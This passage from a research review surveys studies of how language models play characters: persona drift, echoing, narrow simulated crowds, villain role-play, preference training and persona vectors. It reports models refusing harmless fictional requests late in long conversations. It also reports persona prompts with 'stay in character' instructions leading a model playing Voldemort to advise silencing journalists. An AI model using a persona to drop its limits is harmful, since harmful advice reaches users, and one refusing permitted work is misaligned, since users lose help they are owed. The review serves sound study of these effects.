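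With the standard format, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations they sampled, depending on which of three models played each part. The rate was highest when GPT-4o-mini played both. With the new labels, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, although an automated judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations. Confusion about who had said what therefore seems to explain much of the echoing in this experiment.

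It can't explain all echoing. In the sales experiment, each agent kept its own record of the conversation and received its partner's messages as input, yet many agents still switched roles. Relabelling was also much less effective against gradual drift. Luo and Laban asked each client about its worries, emotions and motives before the conversation and at intervals during it, and measured how much the answers changed. The new labels reduced drift in most cases, but often only slightly, and for one of the three models they made no reliable difference to drift in motives.

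### A partner's influence and a model's habits

Research on drift began with agents that talked to copies of themselves. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of such a conversation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed that the system prompt has less influence on what comes next as the conversation grows, because it becomes a smaller part of the text. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), Choi and colleagues followed conversations for 36 turns. The larger models drifted more than the smaller ones, and giving an agent a persona did not guarantee a stable identity.

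When both speakers are the same model, however, they have the same habits, so a character that drifts towards its partner may end up sounding the same as one that drifts towards the model's defaults. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) therefore compares debates between two copies of one model with debates between different models. In each 20-turn debate, one agent supported a controversial proposal and the other opposed it. An embedding model turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.

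When copies of the same model debated each other, the replies started out roughly similar across all the models, but each model's replies then moved towards a pattern of their own. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend. Two characters with opposite instructions can end up sounding alike because the same model plays both.

To measure a partner's influence, call the end point of model A's debates with itself *a*, the end point of model B's debates with itself *b*, and A's end point in a debate with B *m*. The pull of B on A is

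pull = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|².

Pull is 0 if A ends where it usually does and 1 if it moves all the way to B's usual end point, ignoring movement in other directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Haiku also usually moved its partners more than they moved it.

These figures probably overstate the influence. If A's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from B, its next debate will probably end somewhat closer to B by chance alone, and the formula will count that as pull. Another of Ko and Geiping's measures avoids this problem. The final replies of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together after the models debated each other than after each debated itself. But two models in the same debate are likely to be discussing the same point when it ends, so some of this similarity may be in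 subject matter.

Habits of speech are better evidence of copying. When Haiku debated itself, it often commented on the conversation instead of the topic, and its partners did so more with Haiku than on their own. Models given to flattery also made their partners more flattering. Some of this is ordinary politeness, since a speaker who receives a compliment may well return one. Such copying counts as leakage only if the character's persona should have prevented it.

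Agents whose replies became more similar did not always come to agree. After each turn, the agents filled in a questionnaire about the proposal. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents on both sides tended to move towards the middle, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to favour it. Grok 4.1's replies grew more similar to its partner's, but their positions stayed apart.

Shared habits and copying can also reinforce each other. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic finding that in over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. Both started with the same tendency, so neither had to learn anything new.

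### A thousand people who never meet

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, 1,144 simulated people answered questions separately, so none could copy or influence another. Each had 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight models played all of them and rated the 44 statements of a standard personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the results with answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

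Each person's 44 answers define a point in 44-dimensional space. A varied population should form a cloud of points similar to the human one. *The Chameleon's Limit* compares the clouds in three ways.

*Coverage* is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. "Nearby" depends on how close the real person's own human neighbours are. *Uniformity* concerns whether the simulated people are spread out or bunched together. The researchers pick random places in the space and add up the distances from each to the nearest simulated person (*P*). They then pick the same number of simulated people and add up the distances from each to the nearest other one (*S*). The score is

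*H* = *P* / (*P* + *S*),

which is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when people bunch together. *Complexity* is the number of independent ways in which people differ from their close neighbours. If the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, then the complexity is *d*. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line but quadruples it on a flat sheet.

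Suppose, for example, that nine real villagers have every combination of low, middling and high scores (1, 3 and 5) for boldness and warmth, so each is 2 points from the nearest neighbour. A model produces nine simulated villagers, three at each of the points (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). Seven of the nine real villagers have a simulated one within 2 points, so coverage is fairly high at 0.78. The two without a match are the bold, cold villager and the timid, warm one. Each simulated villager is identical to two others, so *S* is zero and *H* is 1. Spreading them evenly along the diagonal would remove the duplicates, but the complexity would still be about 1 instead of 2, because a villager's boldness would determine their warmth.

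| | Coverage | Bunching (*H*) | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap between high and low (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
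| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models had a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, about half the human figure or less. The questionnaire measures five personality traits, and each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait. If a model answered only from those levels and ignored details such as the persona's job and hobbies, its characters would differ in roughly five ways and form up to 243 groups (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). This would fit both the low complexity and the bunching, but the experiment doesn't prove that it is the cause.

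By contrast, the people MiniMax-M2-Her simulated varied in more ways than real people did, but hardly any real person had a simulated counterpart. The simulated people's answers also had little to do with their assigned personalities, so much of the variety may have been noise.

Coverage and complexity grew only slowly as the researchers increased the sample from 50 personas to 1,100, and both stayed far below the human level. Training on role-play did not reliably help either. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on literary characters. The fine-tuned model gave the middle answer, 3, to 83.7% of the questions.

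The results cover mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All eight models had been through post-training, so the results can't show whether the narrowness began during post-training or in the base models.

### Why faithful characters can make a polarised crowd

The last two columns of the table, fidelity and gap, show a less obvious problem. Fidelity is the rank correlation between personas' assigned levels and their scores, so it is high when personas described as outgoing score above those described as shy. The gap, known as Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the average scores of the high and low groups, divided by the typical spread within a group. Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 7.

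A model can get a high fidelity score by treating its characters as stereotypes. Suppose all the characters described as outgoing score close to 4.5 and all those described as shy score close to 1.5. The two groups don't overlap, so the ranking is excellent. If the spread within each group is 0.25 points, *d* is 3 / 0.25 = 12. Average scores on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4 points, so Qwen3-32B's *d* of 13.7 means that the typical spread within each group is less than 0.3 points, and characters in the same group score almost identically.

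*The Chameleon's Limit* compares these gaps with differences between groups of real people, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5. That makes the models look worse than they are, because those groups were not selected for high or low scores on the trait. A fairer benchmark is the gap between the top and bottom thirds of people ranked on a normally distributed trait, which would be about 4.1. If the middle third counted as neutral, the fidelity score would be about 0.94, the highest possible with three groups of equal size.

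Qwen3-32B also scored 0.94 but had a gap more than three times as large, so high fidelity by this measure does not require such extreme groups, though the score does not penalise them. The trade-off between fidelity and diversity may therefore not be inevitable, but the two did conflict in these eight models. Lower fidelity did not guarantee more diversity either, as MiniMax-M2-Her shows.

### The same model on a different task

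A model that makes simulated people alike in one task may not do so in another. The same simulated people also judged 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest range of answers on the personality questionnaire, but the widest range and the highest complexity of the eight models on the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the lowest complexity on the moral scenarios, where all 1,144 of its simulated people gave the same answer to 17 of them.

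A persona that includes "highly extraverted" almost contains the answer to a question about being talkative. It gives much less guidance on whether to report a friend's crime, so the model has to infer an answer from all the persona's attributes or fall back on its own moral judgement. A model that relies on its own judgement and has firm moral defaults would give every character the same answer.

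Varied answers are not necessarily better, however. Political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in moral answers in any model. The characters simulated by CoSER-Llama-8B disagreed with each other, but their disagreements had little to do with the political views in their personas. The researchers had no human answers to these scenarios, so they could not check whether the disagreements were realistic.

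When the simulated people introduced themselves in their own words, on average 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. Qwen3-4B was the most consistent across three introductions by the same person, partly because it used a template. With MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation in language was between introductions by the same person.

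### When more description makes characters more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding detail to character descriptions, the obvious way to keep characters distinct, can make them more alike. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added details such as education, decision-making style and personal background. At each step, they asked every persona the same questions about taste and opinion, and averaged the model's activations (its internal numbers) as it answered. The distance between two personas' averages showed how differently the model processed them.

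In Qwen-72B, the mean distance fell 59%, from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest. If the added details had no effect, the mean would have fallen only a little, because personas with the same age and gender would have become duplicates. With ten combinations of age and gender, for example, about one pair in ten would match, lowering the mean by roughly a tenth. The larger drop suggests that the added details also weakened the effect of age and gender.

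Longer prompts alone do not explain the drop in distances between characters. Describing the same attributes at greater length, up to more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), did not steadily shrink the distances. Post-training probably contributes, because the drop in a Llama model was 29% before post-training and 55% after. In the base version of Qwen-72B, the drop was about 35%.

Closer activations do not necessarily mean more similar behaviour, so the researchers also tested predictions about real people. In one test, simulated readers predicted whether a company's social media posts would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. In another, the researchers chose pairs of social groups that disagreed strongly in real surveys and checked whether the simulated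 groups disagreed too. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative. On ratings of websites, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.37, meaning that groups that differed more in reality tended to differ less in the simulation.

Adding detail did not always make the personas worse, and the choice of attributes mattered more than their number. Combinations such as education and gender kept personas more distinct and their answers closer to those of humans, while political identity and income often had the opposite effect.

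### Recognisable but still too alike

The characters in a simulated crowd can be quite easy to recognise. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a small social network whose members posted and commented under personas taken from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. The researchers rotated the roles among five models, so that different models played the same persona in different runs.

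They then trained a classifier on the frequencies of words and short strings of letters in 145,090 posts and comments. Given a single text it had not been trained on, the classifier picked the right one of 43 personas 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. This worked for every model, though Gemma's personas were easier to tell apart (50.8%) than Qwen's (22.3%).

A similar classifier identified which of five models had written a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had never seen. This accuracy is higher than for identifying personas, but choosing among five models is easier than choosing among 43 personas, and the persona result is stronger relative to chance. In a more informative test, the researchers averaged all the texts that each model had written for each persona and looked for the closest match. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model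 playing a different persona, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The model also had more influence than the persona on how other members responded. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much of the variation in comments per post each could explain on its own:

| Number of models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
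| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, including from other models. When Magistral-Small played the same personas, they received 23% fewer comments per post. These differences came from the length and style of the posts. Once the researchers accounted for those, knowing the model or the persona added almost nothing to the explanation. Most simulations use only one model, so every member shares the same style and this effect can't be seen.

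A classifier can tell characters apart if the differences between them are large compared with the random variation in what each one says. Whether a crowd is diverse enough depends instead on how large those differences are compared with the differences between real people. Suppose two simulated villagers score 3.0 and 3.2 for boldness, and their scores vary by only 0.02 from day to day. A classifier could tell them apart essentially every time. Two real villagers might score 1.5 and 4.5, which is 15 times further apart, but if their scores vary by 1.5 points, the best classifier would be right only about 84% of the time.

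Characters can also talk about different things and be alike in every other way. When Roytburg and Ippolito gave a classifier all of an agent's posts together, it identified the persona 73% of the time from the words and 22% of the time from a measure designed to capture only style. It identified the underlying model 80% of the time from the words and 76% from the style measure. The persona seems to show mainly in what a character talks about, and the model in how it talks. A security expert and a fan of racing cars are easy to tell apart by their subjects, even if they are equally patient and make the same kind of joke.

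The same caution applies to Luo and Laban's simulated clients. For each conversation, they found the other conversation in which the client's words were most similar. It belonged to the same persona in 50% to 99% of cases, depending on the models, compared with 2% by chance. But each persona had its own problem to discuss, so the matches may reflect the problem instead of the person. A stricter test would give every client the same problem and check whether they still sounded like different people and differed as much as real clients do.

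## How much of the default assistant remains in a played character

A character can have its own name, history and favourite subjects and still make the choices the model would have made without a persona. For example, Caspar Wick, a restorer in a short story, refuses to leave his colleague Nell alone in a hostile house. His persona may have made him loyal, or the model may make almost any character refuse in that position. Replaying the moment without the persona is one way to find out.

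### One choice, played twice

Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *ANIMASK*. They took 20 English short stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and turned roughly the first 50% to 70% of each into a simulated world. The characters then continued the story from there. In each run, one model played all the main characters, with a separate card listing each one's traits, relationships, goals and memories. Another model worked out the consequences of their actions, but nothing steered the plot. Six models each played all 40 stories.

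A judge model then found 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences. At each one, the researchers replaced the persona card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model playing the character choose again with the same history.

The comparison rests on splitting a choice into two factors. Let *a* be an action, *c* the persona and *h* the history. Then

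P(*a* | *c*, *h*) ∝ *q*(*a* | *c*, *h*) × *w*(*a* | *h*),

where *q* is how strongly the persona calls for the action and *w* is how readily the model produces it whatever the persona. Suppose that in Caspar's position the model's own weights are 0.6 for playing along while looking for a way out, 0.3 for refusing and 0.1 for giving in. His persona's weights for the same actions are 0.15, 0.8 and 0.05. The products are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.005, so Caspar refuses about 72% of the time, although the model alone would have him refuse only 30% of the time. If the model's weight for an action is zero, no persona can produce it.

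The researchers could not observe these weights, so the judge placed each action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes:

- *yield*: give way;
- *hold*: wait or avoid acting;
- *press*: pursue a goal by ordinary means;
- *oppose*: openly refuse or challenge someone;
- *cross*: use force, threats, theft or deception.

The judge also read the card and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the step the persona called for. It could add a neighbouring step if the card clearly supported one. *Adherence* is the share of decisions in which the action matches a step the judge named. *Efficacy* is the share in which the action matches and the model takes a different step without the card.

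In Caspar's story, Lady Isolde Varne orders her servant to keep the front door shut and put the two visitors in separate rooms. Caspar's card makes loyalty to a trusted companion more important than his own comfort, so the judge expects him to oppose her. With the card, GPT-5.5's Caspar refuses to be separated from Nell, which counts as *oppose*. Without it, he walks towards the room as directed and looks for exits, which counts as *press*. His choice therefore belongs in the lower left cell of this table, which also gives the share of GPT-5.5's decisions in each cell:

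| | Action fits the persona | Action does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same step without the card | Persona obeyed but not needed: 69% | Persona overridden: 6% |
| Different step without the card | Persona effective: 17% | Neither: 8% |

### How much the persona changed

The main results cover 2,824 of the decisions. The researchers excluded characters who strayed too far from their cards in interviews during the story or who failed the knowledge audit described earlier.

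| Model | Fits the persona without the card (%) | Fits with the card (%) | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 86 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73 | 83 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81 | 83 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74 | 86 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74 | 84 | 16 |

The model's default already fitted the persona on about three choices in four. Gemini's characters scored 83% on adherence with their character cards and 81% without them, so the 83% is weak evidence that Gemini follows personas well. Evaluations that score only how well a character fits its description can't distinguish a model that follows the persona from one whose default already fits it.

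Efficacy was below one in five for every model, but personas may have affected more choices than that. The character had a card earlier in the story, so its persona had already shaped the history that the model reread after the card was removed. If Caspar had spent twelve rounds protecting Nell, the model could infer his loyalty from that history. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the persona could have changed between 17% and 86% of the choices.

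Chance could inflate measured efficacy, because the model's replies vary from run to run and it made each choice only once with the card and once without it. In roughly 5% to 8% of decisions, the action fitted the persona without the card but not with it. Some of these reversals are probably random, and random changes in the other direction would count as successes for the persona. Repeating each choice with the card in place would show how often the action changes by chance.

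### Caution, or a pull towards the middle?

When the default fell outside the persona's range, it was usually too cautious. It was milder than the persona called for in about one decision in six and more forceful in about one in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who a character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. The results with the cards in place, pooled over all six models, are less one-sided:

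| Step called for | Share of decisions (%) | Action matches (%) | Milder (%) | More forceful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 69 | 3 | 28 |
| Press | 52.9 | 86 | 3 | 11 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Cross | 17.5 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Characters who should have crossed a line acted too mildly 20% of the time. Because *cross* is the top of the scale, any miss there has to be milder, so this figure doesn't by itself show a ceiling on how far the model will go. Likewise, characters who should have yielded could only miss by being too forceful, and a third of them did. Weighted by how common each step on the scale was, these figures imply that characters with cards acted too mildly in about 7% of decisions and too forcefully in about 10%. The cards corrected more than half of the model's excess caution but hardly any of its excess force. A tendency to pursue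 goals by ordinary means would explain both kinds of miss better than caution alone.

Removing the card did not turn characters into polite assistants either. They still crossed a line 66% of the time when the persona called for it, probably because the story had already established what they were like.

Characters could also describe themselves accurately and then act differently. Isolde's card puts her supremacy above any moral restraint, and when Claude played her, she scored perfectly on her traits in every interview. Yet at one point where the card called for force, she backed off, just as she did without the card. Across characters, interview scores had little or no relationship to how often the persona changed what the characters did. A developer who checks a character by asking about its values may therefore learn little about its behaviour.

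The caution was clearer in the stories' endings. Human writers resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but a character achieved a goal in only seven of the 240 simulated versions. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but with all six models she neither accepts nor refuses. Almost half of the simulations ended in a standstill, and most of the others reached the round limit with the story unresolved.

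The default assistant's habits could produce such endings, but so could the simulation. Every character's instructions allowed caution, hesitation and waiting, and warned against adding drama for its own sake. The same model also ran the world in every simulation. Changing the instructions and the model that runs the world would show how much of the shared pattern comes from the models playing the characters.

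### Villains who shout instead of scheming

If the default assistant holds characters back, the effect should be clearest in characters meant to be its opposite. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model looked for lines that didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 to 5 for severity. Scores started at 5 and fell by half a point for every point of severity, with a further deduction for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogues.

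| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Performance dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness was enough to make a character harder to play. Letting models reason before replying did not help.

In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants the secretive king Erawan to let her into his tower. When Claude Opus 4.1 played both characters, Maeve called him an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, had them test each other with smiles and veiled provocations. Claude's version is more hostile but less villainous, because Maeve's power depends on deceit. On the *ANIMASK* scale, lying counts as crossing a line, while an insult counts only as opposition, so Claude's Maeve would have taken a milder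 step even though she sounded angrier.

Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. They point out that hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the villains' most heavily penalised traits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because loyal characters lost more points than cruel or manipulative ones at every level where the comparison included both, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model avoid loyalty. Villains could also be hard to play for other reasons, such as having to say one thing while planning another.

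A better test compares the same model before and after the relevant training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, did this with OLMo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They compared the version trained on example replies with the next one, which had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a model sees pairs of replies and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Each version acted out scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o scored the results.

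| | Mostly moral cast | Mostly immoral cast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score before DPO | 19.70 | 15.37 | 4.3 |
| Overall score after DPO | 25.42 | 17.79 | 7.6 |
| Fidelity to character before DPO | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.4 |
| Fidelity to character after DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.7 |

DPO improved the scenes overall, including those with immoral casts, but nearly halved the immoral casts' scores for faithfulness to their profiles. This is good evidence that preference training can make a model worse at playing immoral characters. But it comes from one model, and immoral casts already had lower overall scores before DPO. That earlier gap could come from the example replies or from the difficulty of the roles. Running the same test on the base model would help distinguish the two.

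### Returning to the default over a hundred rounds

The default assistant can also come back gradually. In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the boastful hunter Gaston, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in the rest.

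The researchers measured change by cutting each conversation at ten points and adding the same test questions after each cut. They also ran every conversation without a persona. The user's lines came from a fixed list, so the character could not copy another model's habits.

The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, more steeply when users asked for help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from their assigned traits and toward the answers the model gave without a persona. Their wording also became more like the model's without a persona. At the start, Gaston's replies contained words such as "Magnificent", while replies without a persona were more likely to mention being an AI. By the end, a pattern-finding program identified 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. Larger models held their characters better, but even the largest lost some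 of them.

Refusals mostly followed the same pattern. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question early on about how to kill someone as painfully as possible, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, however, characters also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which models without a persona seldom refused, so the change is not simply a return to the default. For example, Gemma at first helped with staging a massacre for a television programme, but later refused to do so "even for a fictional TV show".

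In *ANIMASK*, by contrast, the characters' interview scores barely changed as the story went on. The stories were shorter, with a median of 18 rounds, and no character was asked for a recipe. The software also put the character's card after the history in each prompt, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues left the persona at the start of the conversation. They suggest, as Li and colleagues did earlier, that the growing conversation dilutes the persona. Repeating their experiment with the persona at the end of the prompt would test this.

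### When the character's values take over

Some models retain much less of the default assistant. PersonaScope (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how fully a model adopts a character and how much its behaviour changes as a result, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first score, adoption depth, depends on whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so when a user asks it to step out of the role. The second, value drift, depends mainly on whether the model helps with harmful requests and gives harmful answers to moral questions.

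They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways:

| How the model received the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with the name and an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

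Every version introduced itself as Voldemort. But when a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had learned from examples refused in the assistant's usual words, while the version given the full system prompt recommended turning the public against the journalists. Giving the model only the name produced less than a third of the value drift that the full prompt did. Much of the change therefore came from the instruction to answer as Voldemort would.

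Depth also depended on the model. With the full system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude rarely refused questions about its identity, but it kept answering as the assistant. Claude models also ranked in the lower half of the villain benchmark despite doing well in general chat. This suggests that some developers train an assistant that is harder to replace with a character.

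A model can adopt a character deeply without adopting harmful values. GPT-4o took on the mystical voice of a persona called Spiral, with a depth of 0.81, but refused all 40 harmful requests. A harmless control persona, Curie, also showed almost no value drift, but the drift score measures only movement towards harm, so it would not detect a change from one set of good values to another.

These results are compatible with the villain benchmark, since a model may give harmful advice in Voldemort's voice and still be unable to sustain a believable plot over a whole scene. Some of the assistant also remained in the deepest version of Voldemort. In one conversation it refused to explain how to make a dangerous gas, then six turns later gave advice on suppressing the press. Berczi and colleagues present this as the gradual erosion of its limits, but the two requests were different, and the model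 might have answered the second one at the start. Most of their configurations used only eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions could change the scores considerably. In one test, the rate at which Voldemort made excuses for his modern knowledge fell from 94% to 55% when the question was less leading.

### The assistant on the user's side of the conversation

The default assistant's preferences can affect even a character with no persona, such as the user in the coin-flip experiment mentioned earlier. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's next task. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result.

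For this message, Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias also appeared across 50 variants in which the researchers changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave each side about a 50% chance.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models on 100 pairs of tasks, varying which task came first, and found the same bias in most of them. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless task a 54% chance, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it 83%. The bias generally grew with model size, while the base models stayed near 50%.

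The coin's bias also tracked the assistant's preferences. When Nguyen asked the models, as the assistant, which task they would rather do, they always chose the harmless one, but more decisively for some pairs than for others. The stronger the preference, the more the coin tended to favour the harmless task (a correlation of 0.46 across all pairs). Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmful sports or financial advice shifted the coin's results towards the harmful task, even though the users in the training data made ordinary requests.

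In OLMo 3.1, the bias appeared during DPO, the stage at which Jun and colleagues found that the model got worse at playing immoral characters. A related OLMo model did not develop the bias during its DPO, which compared the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct in chats. Training a model to prefer certain conduct in its assistant may therefore change how it writes other people.

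The assistant's character is not evident in everything a chat model writes. When Marks and colleagues left out the chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it always changed the subject.

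There are three proposed explanations for the coin flips. Two, discussed earlier, are that the network may have acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's, and that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. The third is that the network has learned a kind of story in which events, including coin flips, turn out the way the assistant would like.

Nguyen's results are compatible with all three, since harmful fine-tuning could have changed the network's preferences, its expectations about stories or the traits that leak. Nguyen proposes testing models that developers have trained to play other distinct characters, to see whether the coin's bias matches the new character's preferences. If it doesn't, the bias comes from something other than the character. Even a match would leave open the possibility that the network has its own preferences, which might have changed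 along with the character's.

A better test would change the character without changing the weights. Suppose the default assistant likes writing limericks and dislikes sorting spreadsheets. A system prompt replaces it with Bruno, an assistant with the opposite tastes, and a coin flip decides which task Bruno must do. If the network predicts events that favour whichever assistant is in the conversation, it should predict spreadsheets more often. If the network has its own preferences, or the default assistant's traits leak into the simulation, it should still predict limericks more often.

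An experimenter could separate those last two possibilities by suppressing the direction in the model's activations that *The Assistant Axis* associates with the default assistant. If the coin then became fair and the model still wrote coherent text, leakage would be the better explanation. If the coin still favoured limericks, the preference would probably belong to the network itself.

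## How the model represents the assistant and its characters internally

The coin-flip test with Bruno requires an experimenter to find the default assistant inside the network and weaken it. *Persona vectors* make both possible, at least roughly. They can also help distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a simulated thief who hands back the silver may have picked up the assistant's honesty or may have a conscience of his own, and the two causes might produce different activations in the model.

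### Computing a persona vector

As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. These are the activations, and one can treat them as a position in a space with several thousand dimensions. A persona vector points from the average position for other characters to the average position for one character:

*v* = mean activations in the role − mean activations in other roles.

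*The Assistant Axis* used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model filtered out replies in which the model didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each role's remaining replies. Because the questions were the same for every role, subtracting one role's average from another's largely cancels out the subject matter.

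If the activations were only two numbers long, they might average (4, 5) when the model plays a pirate and (1, 1) when it plays anyone else. The pirate vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new reply is scored by multiplying its activations by the vector, number by number, adding the products and dividing by the length. A reply with activations (2, 3) scores (3 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 3.6. The average pirate reply scores 6.4 and the average reply in other roles scores 1.4, so this reply is 44% of the way from the other roles' average to the pirate average.

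A high score shows only that the direction goes along with pirate talk. It might reflect a few nautical words and have no effect on what the model does next. To find out, researchers *steer* the model by changing its activations as it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × *v*.

A pirate direction affects behaviour if adding it to an ordinary assistant's activations makes the assistant act like a pirate, and subtracting it makes a model prompted to play a pirate act less like one. Beckmann and Butlin report that this kind of steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and does almost nothing in the late ones. This suggests that a persona direction influences later processing and not just the final wording. They also describe directions for single traits, which researchers find by taking a model's activations when it is told to show a trait and subtracting its activations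 when it is told to suppress that trait. One such direction, for "evil", is involved in emergent misalignment.

### The assistant among 275 roles

The researchers computed role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differed next most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model.

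In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the way in from either end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles, and got a similar direction.

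When the researchers started from 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction again ran from traits one would expect of an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, to flippant and bitter ones. This check is useful because the choice of roles could have influenced the first result. A list of only professions, for example, might have varied mainly in some other way.

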